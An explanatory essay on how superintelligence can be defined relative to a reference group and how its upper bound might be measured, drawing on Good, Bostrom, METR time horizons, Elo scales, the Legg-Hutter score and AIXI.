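# Superintelligence as a relative measure: the upper bound of intelligence and how close humans come to it

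## Superintelligence as a comparison, and four meanings of its upper bound

A superintelligence is something whose cognitive ability far exceeds that of a stated reference group across nearly all tasks that matter. The reference group is the person or people used for comparison, with their tools and time stated. The term is relative, like "tall". A ten-year-old is tall compared with six-year-olds but short compared with basketball players. Most writing on the subject compares machines with humans, and an AI system that met this definition relative to humans would be an artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

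The idea goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual modern sense. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) applied it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them creative scientific work, wisdom and dealing with other people. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured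 brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious.

Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by comparison with the most capable individual humans, and both require it to surpass them across a broad range of intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it can do nothing else. Breadth is also hard to establish. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it.

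Neither definition sets an upper limit. A mind slightly past the threshold and a mind a billion times further on are both superintelligences. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) declined to predict what later machines would be like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, nobody knows how smart a biological or synthetic mind can be.

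Measuring how fast ability grows does not settle the matter either. Ord, who thinks there may well be some conceptual or practical limit to capability, gives the standard equation for growth under a ceiling. Without a ceiling, capability A grows exponentially at the rate kA, where k is a constant. A ceiling K reduces that rate to kA − kA²/K, which makes the proportional growth rate k(1 − A/K). When capability is at a thousandth of the ceiling, proportional growth is therefore 0.1% slower than it would be without one, and even at a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% slower. Real ceilings need not follow this curve, but if they follow a similar one, someone far below the limit could hardly tell from the pace of progress alone that a limit exists, let alone where it is.

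(The words have lately picked up a looser use. President Trump wants to rename AI in general "Super Intelligence", Tom's Guide reported, and The A.V. Club (2026) treated the new name as a branding exercise. A product can carry that label without being a superintelligence relative to anybody.)

### Three ways of being better

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, according to what makes the mind better.

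Speed superintelligence is human thinking done much faster. A human mind running a million times faster than normal would do a thousand years of thinking in just under nine hours. Its ideas might all be ones that an ordinary person could reach with a thousand years to think.

Collective superintelligence comes from joining many smaller minds. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, illustrates this with a company that designs every part of a smartphone, which no single engineer could do. The company is not itself a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

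A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans and at least as fast. AISafety.info judges that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did, because the work does not split into ten thousand average-sized pieces. A quality superintelligence would surpass Einstein by a much larger margin than he surpassed those physicists. In another comparison, from Bostrom's chapter, chimpanzees do not arrive at algebra even with more time or in greater numbers.

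*Superintelligence 5* uses baking to illustrate the difference between these. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, by baking more cakes or by baking better cakes. The guide also questions whether collective intelligence is a separate kind of "better", since joining minds together seems more like a means of getting speed or quality. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also have to spend effort on communication, and can only share work that can be divided. The guide concludes that a fast enough single mind could do at least as well as a comparable group on anything, except perhaps where the group benefits from combining different knowledge and approaches. Even that exception is weak, because a fast mind could try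 the different approaches in turn.

For finding an upper bound, the three forms differ most in how easy they are to quantify. Speed has a unit and minds can be counted, but quality has no unit. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thought by ten, so nobody can set a bound on quality until somebody proposes a measure of it.

### Intelligence, knowledge, resources and power

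A brilliant chemist on a beach with no instruments or books could reason for a year without finding out whether the local drinking water contains arsenic, because arsenic at a level of parts per billion has no colour, taste or smell. An average technician in a modern laboratory could measure the concentration with a mass spectrometer in a morning. The technician does far better at this task, but few people would conclude that the technician is more intelligent. The difference comes from the laboratory, since the chemist could do the same with that equipment, and perhaps something the technician would not have thought of.

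Swapping the room separates intelligence from resources. Knowledge is harder to separate, because people keep it when they change rooms. The technician knows that arsenic is a poison and that each element has its own atomic mass, but learned both from a textbook, after other people had worked them out over centuries. A fair test is to give both people the same lessons on a subject new to both and see who gets further. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to machines in *From AGI to ASI*, a study written mostly at Google DeepMind. They argue that anyone comparing a trained AI model with an ideal learner should first give the ideal learner the same training data.

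Power over the world is the capacity to bring about outcomes, and intelligence is only one source of it. A head of state of ordinary ability can order a dam built, which the cleverest hydrologist in the country cannot do. Even extreme intelligence would not confer unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, so experiments on living organisms can't be rushed unless someone can simulate them accurately enough, and that building things takes time, energy and materials however good the design. They conclude that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. These limits should not be much comfort, however. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry on the term, compares them to the finite heat of a supernova, against which a flame-retardant suit would still be no protection.

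These distinctions affect any ranking. If tools count towards human intelligence, the human level rises whenever somebody invents a tool. Genewein and colleagues take this to the absurd conclusion that humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it. The opposite mistake is to infer intelligence directly from large achievements. A civilisation that had spread across a galaxy would command vast resources, but its individual members might be no cleverer than humans.

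These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. Written numerals are a tool, but someone who grew up with them does sums differently even without paper, and it would be odd to insist that their thinking hasn't improved at all. No formula will make the distinctions exact, but we can state which tools, which knowledge and how much time each side has, and then compare.

### Four upper bounds

"The upper bound of intelligence in the universe" can mean four things, and a person may be close to one and very far from another.

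The *theoretical maximum* is the best score that any agent could reach on a given measure, ignoring physical limits. A careful child can reach it in tic-tac-toe, because perfect play guarantees at least a draw and no player can guarantee more. Yudkowsky's definition allows for such cases by requiring a superintelligence to be either optimal or significantly better than all humans in each cognitive domain. For intelligence in general, Genewein and colleagues place AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, at the upper end of the scale.

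The *physical maximum* is the most intelligence that the laws of physics and a given stock of matter and energy allow. The definition has to include the stock because a computer the size of a planet can hold more information than one the size of a skull. Physics limits how much information a given volume and a given amount of energy can contain. Bostrom concluded from this in 1998 that exponential growth in computing power must eventually stop, barring new physics. A civilisation expanding into space can travel no faster than light, so the volume it controls grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth would eventually outrun that. Human brains do not seem close to the physical maximum, at least in their parts. *Superintelligence 5* puts the components available to digital minds at ten million times the speed of neurons, though faster parts do not necessarily make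 a better mind.

The *greatest existing intelligence* is the most intelligent thing in the universe now. We can't derive it from theory. An engineer might use biomechanics to work out how fast a four-legged animal could run, but would have to observe real animals to learn that the cheetah is the fastest. The greatest existing intelligence might be just below the physical maximum, or it might be a species much like *Homo sapiens* that happens to have had no competition.

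The *greatest intelligence within reach* is the most intelligent thing that can affect us, or that we can observe, over a stated time. The time matters because nothing travels faster than light. A message sent today by a civilisation a thousand light-years away would take a thousand years to reach us, so over the next century that civilisation could affect us only through what it has already done. We could still observe it, but only as it was a thousand years earlier.

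On a single measure, the four upper bounds are in descending order, with two provisos. First, the physical maximum has to refer to all the matter in the universe, since a civilisation that controls a galaxy could easily exceed the most that one solar system allows. Second, the order of the last two holds only for things that exist today, because a machine built in 2040 would be within reach over the next fifty years but does not exist yet.

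Invented numbers show how much the four upper bounds can differ. Suppose that on some agreed measure the theoretical maximum is 1,000 and the physical maximum, using all the matter that exists, is 600. The greatest existing intelligence is a civilisation that scores 200 and arose a billion years ago, three billion light-years from Earth. Humanity scores 5, which is 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, less than 1% of the physical maximum, and one-fortieth of the other civilisation's score. But light from when that civilisation arose won't reach Earth for about two billion years, so nobody on Earth could detect it or be harmed by it in the next million. If nothing nearer scores higher than humanity, then humanity would be the greatest intelligence within reach over that period, despite its low score.

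The invented case leaves out humanity's nearest rivals, which are machines on Earth. Present AI models already surpass humans in many respects but lack generality, according to Genewein and colleagues. The feats these researchers list include a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Humanity could therefore lose first place within reach to an AI system.

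The comparison also needs a definition of "we". Good and Bostrom had a single human in mind, though a median adult and a Nobel laureate would score differently. An organisation, such as a company or a research institute, can do things that none of its members can, but Bostrom in 1998 refused to count companies or even the scientific community as superintelligences. He argued that they were not intellects and that in many fields they did much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The largest group that "we" could mean is humanity as a whole, some eight billion people with their libraries, instruments and institutions. Its score depends heavily on whether the AI systems that people now run count as its tools or its competitors.

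## Better than whom, at what, and by how much

A claim that something is superintelligent is incomplete unless it states whom the thing surpasses, at which tasks, and by how much. Good and Bostrom compared superintelligence with the cleverest individual humans. Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that, at minimum, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated learning of 2010. It also finishes sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time.

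Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years. At a salary of $100,000 a year, that is $10 billion of labour on one problem, and the machine has about a year to do better. The group is also idealised, because it can recruit from the whole human population and work at whatever size suits the problem. If one member would do best alone, her result counts as the group's. No employer has ever run such a team, and nobody is likely to assemble one for a comparison, so anyone applying the definition would have to estimate what it would achieve. The estimate could perhaps be based on what a specialised research field or a large corporation gets done in a decade, since Genewein and colleagues have groups of that size in mind.

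The same researchers use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a far less capable system, one about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. A machine that equalled a good specialist in every field but surpassed none of them would fall between the two definitions. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on whom it is compared with. It would easily outperform any one person in nearly every field, because nobody is at once a good virologist, a good tax lawyer and a good translator of Persian, but it would not outperform the best person in any field. Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though below their own standard.

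Limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010 keeps the standard from rising as AI improves, since people can do more with every new tool. The limit also prevents the experts from building an ASI and asking it for the answer, which Genewein and colleagues judge they could not do in ten years with that technology.

However, a standard fixed at one date doesn't change as people become more capable. A research team in 2026 can have AI models write its code, which no team could do in 2010. A future system might outperform the experts of 2010 by a factor of ten and still add little to what people of its own day achieve with their other tools. It would be a superintelligence relative to the 2010 experts but not relative to its contemporaries.

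Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date. A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of humans. A pocket calculator passes this test for long multiplication, since a mathematician's help would not improve its answers. Passing it for every kind of thinking would be much harder. People working with a powerful AI might still contribute something long after the AI alone had overtaken the experts of 2010, so this standard could be considerably higher than the first. Genewein and colleagues call it the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it, partly because the name is misleading. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still be needed to use the system for things that people find worthwhile.

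### Percentiles, people and hours

Other schemes grade systems on a scale instead of setting one threshold. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate systems by performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the upper levels. A "Competent" general AI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" one outperforms every human. On this scale, the general AI systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it resembles the top level, except that it must outperform large groups of experts, not just individual experts.

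A percentile means little unless we know who is in the sample. Fewer than one adult in a thousand worldwide reads Finnish, so a system that recognised a few hundred Finnish words would do better than more than 99% of the world's adults, but worse than most eight-year-olds in Helsinki. Comparing the system only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill, avoids this problem, but somebody must then decide how much Finnish makes a person skilled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, says that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits abilities that nearly everybody has, such as memory and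 attention, better than skills that few people have, such as reading Finnish.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed comparing a system with *n* people working for time *t*. Keeping the two numbers separate distinguishes cases that a count of person-years would treat as equal. Ten thousand people working for ten years supply 100,000 person-years, and so do 36.5 million people working for one day. The second group could sort a very large pile of photographs, but it could not finish an experiment in which cells have to grow for a month, and its members would have no time to read each other's results, let alone build on them. A system might likewise beat an expert who has an hour and lose to the same expert given a year. The standard of Genewein and colleagues is a single point in this scheme, with *n* in the tens of thousands and *t* at ten years. The two numbers do not specify what tools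 the people have, so the date must be specified separately.

### A calculator, a protein model and an uneven profile

All these definitions also require breadth, and three cases show how differently they handle it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that computers have long outperformed humans at arithmetic. A calculator is far better at long division than a person with a pencil. But it is no better than the reference group of Genewein and colleagues, because experts in 2010 had calculators. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of Morris and colleagues' table of levels, which places calculator software at Level 0, "No AI".

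A calculator is harder to account for when it is part of a larger system. Burnell and colleagues argue that testers should evaluate an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a system works and its parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also want humans to take the tests under the same conditions as the machine, with the same access to external tools. These two rules conflict if the machine has a built-in calculator and the humans have none. The simplest remedy is to give the humans calculators too, but a test of mental arithmetic would then no longer measure that skill in either the humans or the machine.

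The second case is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman but narrow, and Genewein and colleagues rule it out as an ASI because it surpasses people in only one domain. Even in that domain, whether it surpasses them depends on how the task is worded. Scientists in 2010 could rarely predict a structure well from the sequence, but they could often determine it by crystallising the protein and firing X-rays at the crystal. Given ten years to find the structure of one particular protein, ten thousand experts would often produce a measurement that deserved more trust than AlphaFold's prediction, but they could not find a hundred million structures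 in that time.

The third case is a system that is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Burnell and colleagues would describe it with a profile showing the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms in each of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Suppose that system A outperforms 99% of people in nine faculties but only 20% in learning, while system B outperforms 91% in all ten. Their averages are almost identical (91.1 and 91). If each faculty accounts for a tenth of all tasks, and the same sample serves for both schemes, A is a Virtuoso because it performs at the 99th percentile on most tasks, while B is only an Expert. Burnell and colleagues would rank B higher, because they consider a system below the human median in even one faculty to have a significant cognitive weakness and to be likely to struggle with at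 least some real work. Weakness in learning is especially limiting, since a system that cannot pick up a new skill does well only at what it already knows.

An average can also hide uneven performance between easy and hard tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, consider two systems that have the same average success but fail on different tasks. Suppose each solves 80 tasks out of 100, but one fails the 20 hardest and the other fails the 20 easiest. On a new test made up only of tasks like the 20 easiest, the first would probably score close to 100% and the second close to zero. Dhar and colleagues therefore want testers to plot success against difficulty and look at the shape of the curve. A system that succeeds up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it is predictable and, in their terms, general, unlike one whose successes are scattered across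 the range.

How much unevenness a definition should tolerate is partly a matter of choice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality. At the fourth, a system operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains, and at the fifth it can do every human cognitive task. A superintelligence has to be far better than its reference group at nearly all tasks that matter, so its breadth would need to be somewhere between the fourth and fifth levels.

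Present systems are uneven in this way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently added tasks that call for judgement to tests that had consisted mostly of programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing what to research next, where success may take years to show.

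### Ranking and distance

A ranking shows which of two things is better, but not by how much. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AI by rank alone. Under its definition, a superhuman AI outperforms the human player in at least one game, does no worse in any other, and plays no game in a way that experts would consider below average. This covers both a program that is slightly better than people at chess and equal to them at everything else, and a program that no human could ever beat at anything.

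Percentiles also give only a ranking, and once a system outperforms everybody in the sample, it stays at 100% however much it improves. IQ has a similar problem. Test designers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score measures how rare a result is among people. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive. An IQ of 10,000 would not tell us how clever a machine is, because no population exists in which that score would have a meaning.

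Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is, and so about which of two systems has more of it. The second is that even if they agreed and could rank every AI system in the world, the ranking would not determine what numbers to assign. If three systems rank first, second and third, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking, and so do 1,000, 10 and 1.

Chess has a better measure than most fields, but even there the choice of scale affects how large the gap between two players looks. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of analysing contests, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. The Elo ratings that chess players use are a logarithm of this strength, adjusted to match an older ranking system. A player of strength *s* has a rating of 400 × log₁₀(*s*) plus a constant. A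 400-point gap therefore means that one player is ten times as strong as the other, so the odds are 10 to 1 and, leaving draws aside, the stronger player wins 10 games in 11.

| Gap in Elo rating | Ratio of strengths | Share of games the stronger player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If a chess program starts level with a human champion and gains 50 Elo points a year while the champion stays the same, its Elo rating rises linearly. Its strength grows exponentially, by about 33% a year or tenfold every eight years. Its share of games won against the champion goes from 50% to 91% in the first eight years, to 99% in the next eight and to 99.9% in the eight after that, which looks like progress coming to a halt. All three descriptions fit the same games, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is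 natural. He warns that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

A measure can even become infinite without anything very remarkable happening. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time it runs between failures. If a machine does a task every minute and gets one in a hundred wrong, it runs for about 100 minutes between failures. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, it runs for about 1,000 minutes. That is ten times better by this measure, but its reliability has risen only from 99% to 99.9%. If it stops making mistakes altogether, the time between failures is infinite and the reliability is 100%, even though its job might be a simple one. Ord uses this pair of measures to show that a curve may rise towards infinity only because of the scale used.

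### What "a thousand times smarter" could mean

The phrase makes sense if it refers to something countable. It could describe a mind that thinks a thousand times faster, or a thousand copies of one mind. In a contest like chess, it could mean thousand-to-one odds, which correspond to a lead of 1,200 Elo points. It could also mean making a thousandth as many mistakes, or learning a new skill from a thousandth as many examples. The last measure would matter most to those who regard intelligence as efficiency in learning, as the AI researcher François Chollet does.

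None of these implies the others. A weak chess player who could think a thousand times faster would play better, but only an experiment could show whether his odds of beating his former self were five to one or a thousand to one. Even if they were a thousand to one, his advantage in chess would not carry over to diplomacy.

The phrase can mean that a mind has a thousand times as much intelligence only if intelligence is measured on a scale with a meaningful zero. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10 degrees, because zero Celsius is the temperature at which water freezes. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees. Elo ratings also have an arbitrary zero, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. By the formula above, the first player is more than 3,000 times as strong.

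On some scales, a thousandfold lead over humans may be impossible. The Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, has a maximum. If humans score more than a thousandth of that maximum, nothing can score a thousand times as much. In the invented example earlier, humanity scored 0.5% of the maximum, so the best conceivable agent would score only 200 times as much. A different measure, with no maximum, might put the same agent a billion times ahead. Saying who is ahead is safer than saying by how much, because changing the scale from strength to Elo changes every ratio but not the order.

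### Time horizons

METR measures AI models in hours of human work, a unit with a clear zero. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, as timed on human experts, that it completes half the time. Newsroom America reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original results. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November. According to Newsroom America, the new tests include tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

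METR describes the people in its small reference group as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelance contractor, so someone who already knew it would usually be quicker. Each task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel and finish in an hour. In Ngo's terms, METR sets *n* at one and measures *t*.

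To find a model's horizon, METR runs the model on many tasks and fits a curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time that humans need, α is the model's ability and β is how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β. If *t* is in minutes, α is 3 and β is 0.6, then log₂(*t*) is 5 and the horizon is 32 minutes. The same model would succeed about 35% of the time on tasks twice as long, and 80% of the time on tasks of about six and a half minutes. The equation has the same form as the one behind Elo ratings, with a task in place of the opponent. A horizon in hours therefore behaves like chess strength, and exponential growth in horizons would be a straight line if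 METR reported their logarithms.

A model's horizon is an average that hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a two-hour horizon in programming does not imply a two-hour horizon in nursing management.

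Ord cautions that a time horizon resembles the average time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks in the test, however long they were, but it might still be less intelligent than a human. For example, it could lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, neither of which the test measures. Other systems could also be far more capable at the skills the test does measure, solving much harder problems with much less computing power.

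The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold improvements.

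The human timings add more uncertainty. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of those tasks, and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a reported ten hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress on these tasks is therefore better established than the gap between a model and a human.

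If the trend continues, the time it takes to reach the standard set by Genewein and colleagues depends on how the experts' work is counted. One expert working full-time for ten years puts in about 20,000 hours. Getting there from 16 hours, the most that METR's earlier tasks could reliably measure, would take just over ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at one doubling every four months. It is equally reasonable to count the labour of all 10,000 experts, which comes to 200 million hours and would take between 23 and 24 doublings, or nearly eight years. We can't tell from METR's data which count is right, because every timing comes from one person working alone. Both calculations also assume that succeeding half the time is enough, whereas Genewein and colleagues require a system that wins reliably.

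Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic check on the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with AI companies' figures on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

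## The theoretical maximum: universal intelligence and AIXI

Percentiles and time horizons both compare machines with people, so neither can show where the top of the scale is. The best-known attempt to measure intelligence without reference to humans is the Legg-Hutter score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expresses each part of it mathematically.

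### Building the score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so a computer program and a person pressing buttons both count.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. A machine tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and a good player will notice and switch to guessing two. The player isn't told whether the coins are fair, so doing well requires learning. Almost any task fits this framework,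 because a designer can decide what earns the reward.

Which of two agents has earned more total reward can depend on when they are compared. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another spends 80 turns exploring, at 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at turn 640 and then stays ahead. Which one is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate by admitting only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own time preference built in. An agent's value V in an environment is its expected total reward there.

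Legg and Hutter's measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong in an IQ test.

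The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

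The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each computable environment μ by that environment's weight, then adds the results.

A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, does badly on this measure. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to its score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. This program scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

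### The agent at the top

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It needs a starting belief, a way to learn and a way to choose actions.

AIXI starts with Solomonoff's prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who developed the underlying theory of prediction in the 1960s. This prior gives every computable environment a probability of 2^(−K), the same weight as in the score. AIXI learns by Bayesian updating, which raises the probability of environments that predicted the latest observation well and lowers that of the others. Suppose three environments start with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and AIXI then observes something impossible in the first. If the other two predicted it equally well, and we ignore all remaining environments, their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3.

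To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses. It averages the results over all the environments that are still possible, weighted by their current probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the "mixture environment", the weighted blend of all the environments in the class. AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up by exploring, and stops when it is sufficiently certain.

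AIXI is the upper bound in the sense that no agent has a higher weighted average. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since AIXI maximises expected reward under the same weights that the score uses. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it. After a dozen rounds any sensible player will be saying yes every time, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI, with no evidence of the danger, would presumably say yes.

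Specialised programs can beat AIXI because their designers have built in knowledge that AIXI would have to acquire. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large neural network might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but as the set broadens, AIXI must eventually overtake any more specialised algorithm, given the same training data. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, which sets a lower limit on the data any learner needs.

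### The choice of reference machine

A small example shows how much the score depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A immediately does what works in the first two environments, which earns it nothing in the third. Agent B earns nothing for the first fifth of its time, while it finds out which environment it is in, and then plays perfectly.

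| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the original weights, A wins 0.75 to 0.70. If we reverse the weights, B wins 0.70 to 0.375, although neither agent has changed. An ideal agent that had to choose between these two strategies would act like A under the original weights and like B under the reversed ones.

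A change of only two bits in the length of two programs is enough to reverse the weights, and a different programming language could easily cause that. Something that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore always relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but in the Legg-Hutter score it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

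Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be if the machine is unrestricted.

Leike and Hutter's main tool is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment where the first departure from the policy leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. Until then, that environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out that departing would not have led to hell.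 In a task that rewards predicting the next bit of a sequence, the policy might get only every third bit right. AIXI would then do worse than someone tossing a coin, who would be right half the time.

An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses another. Conversely, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum. For an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a machine on which every policy is equally good. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

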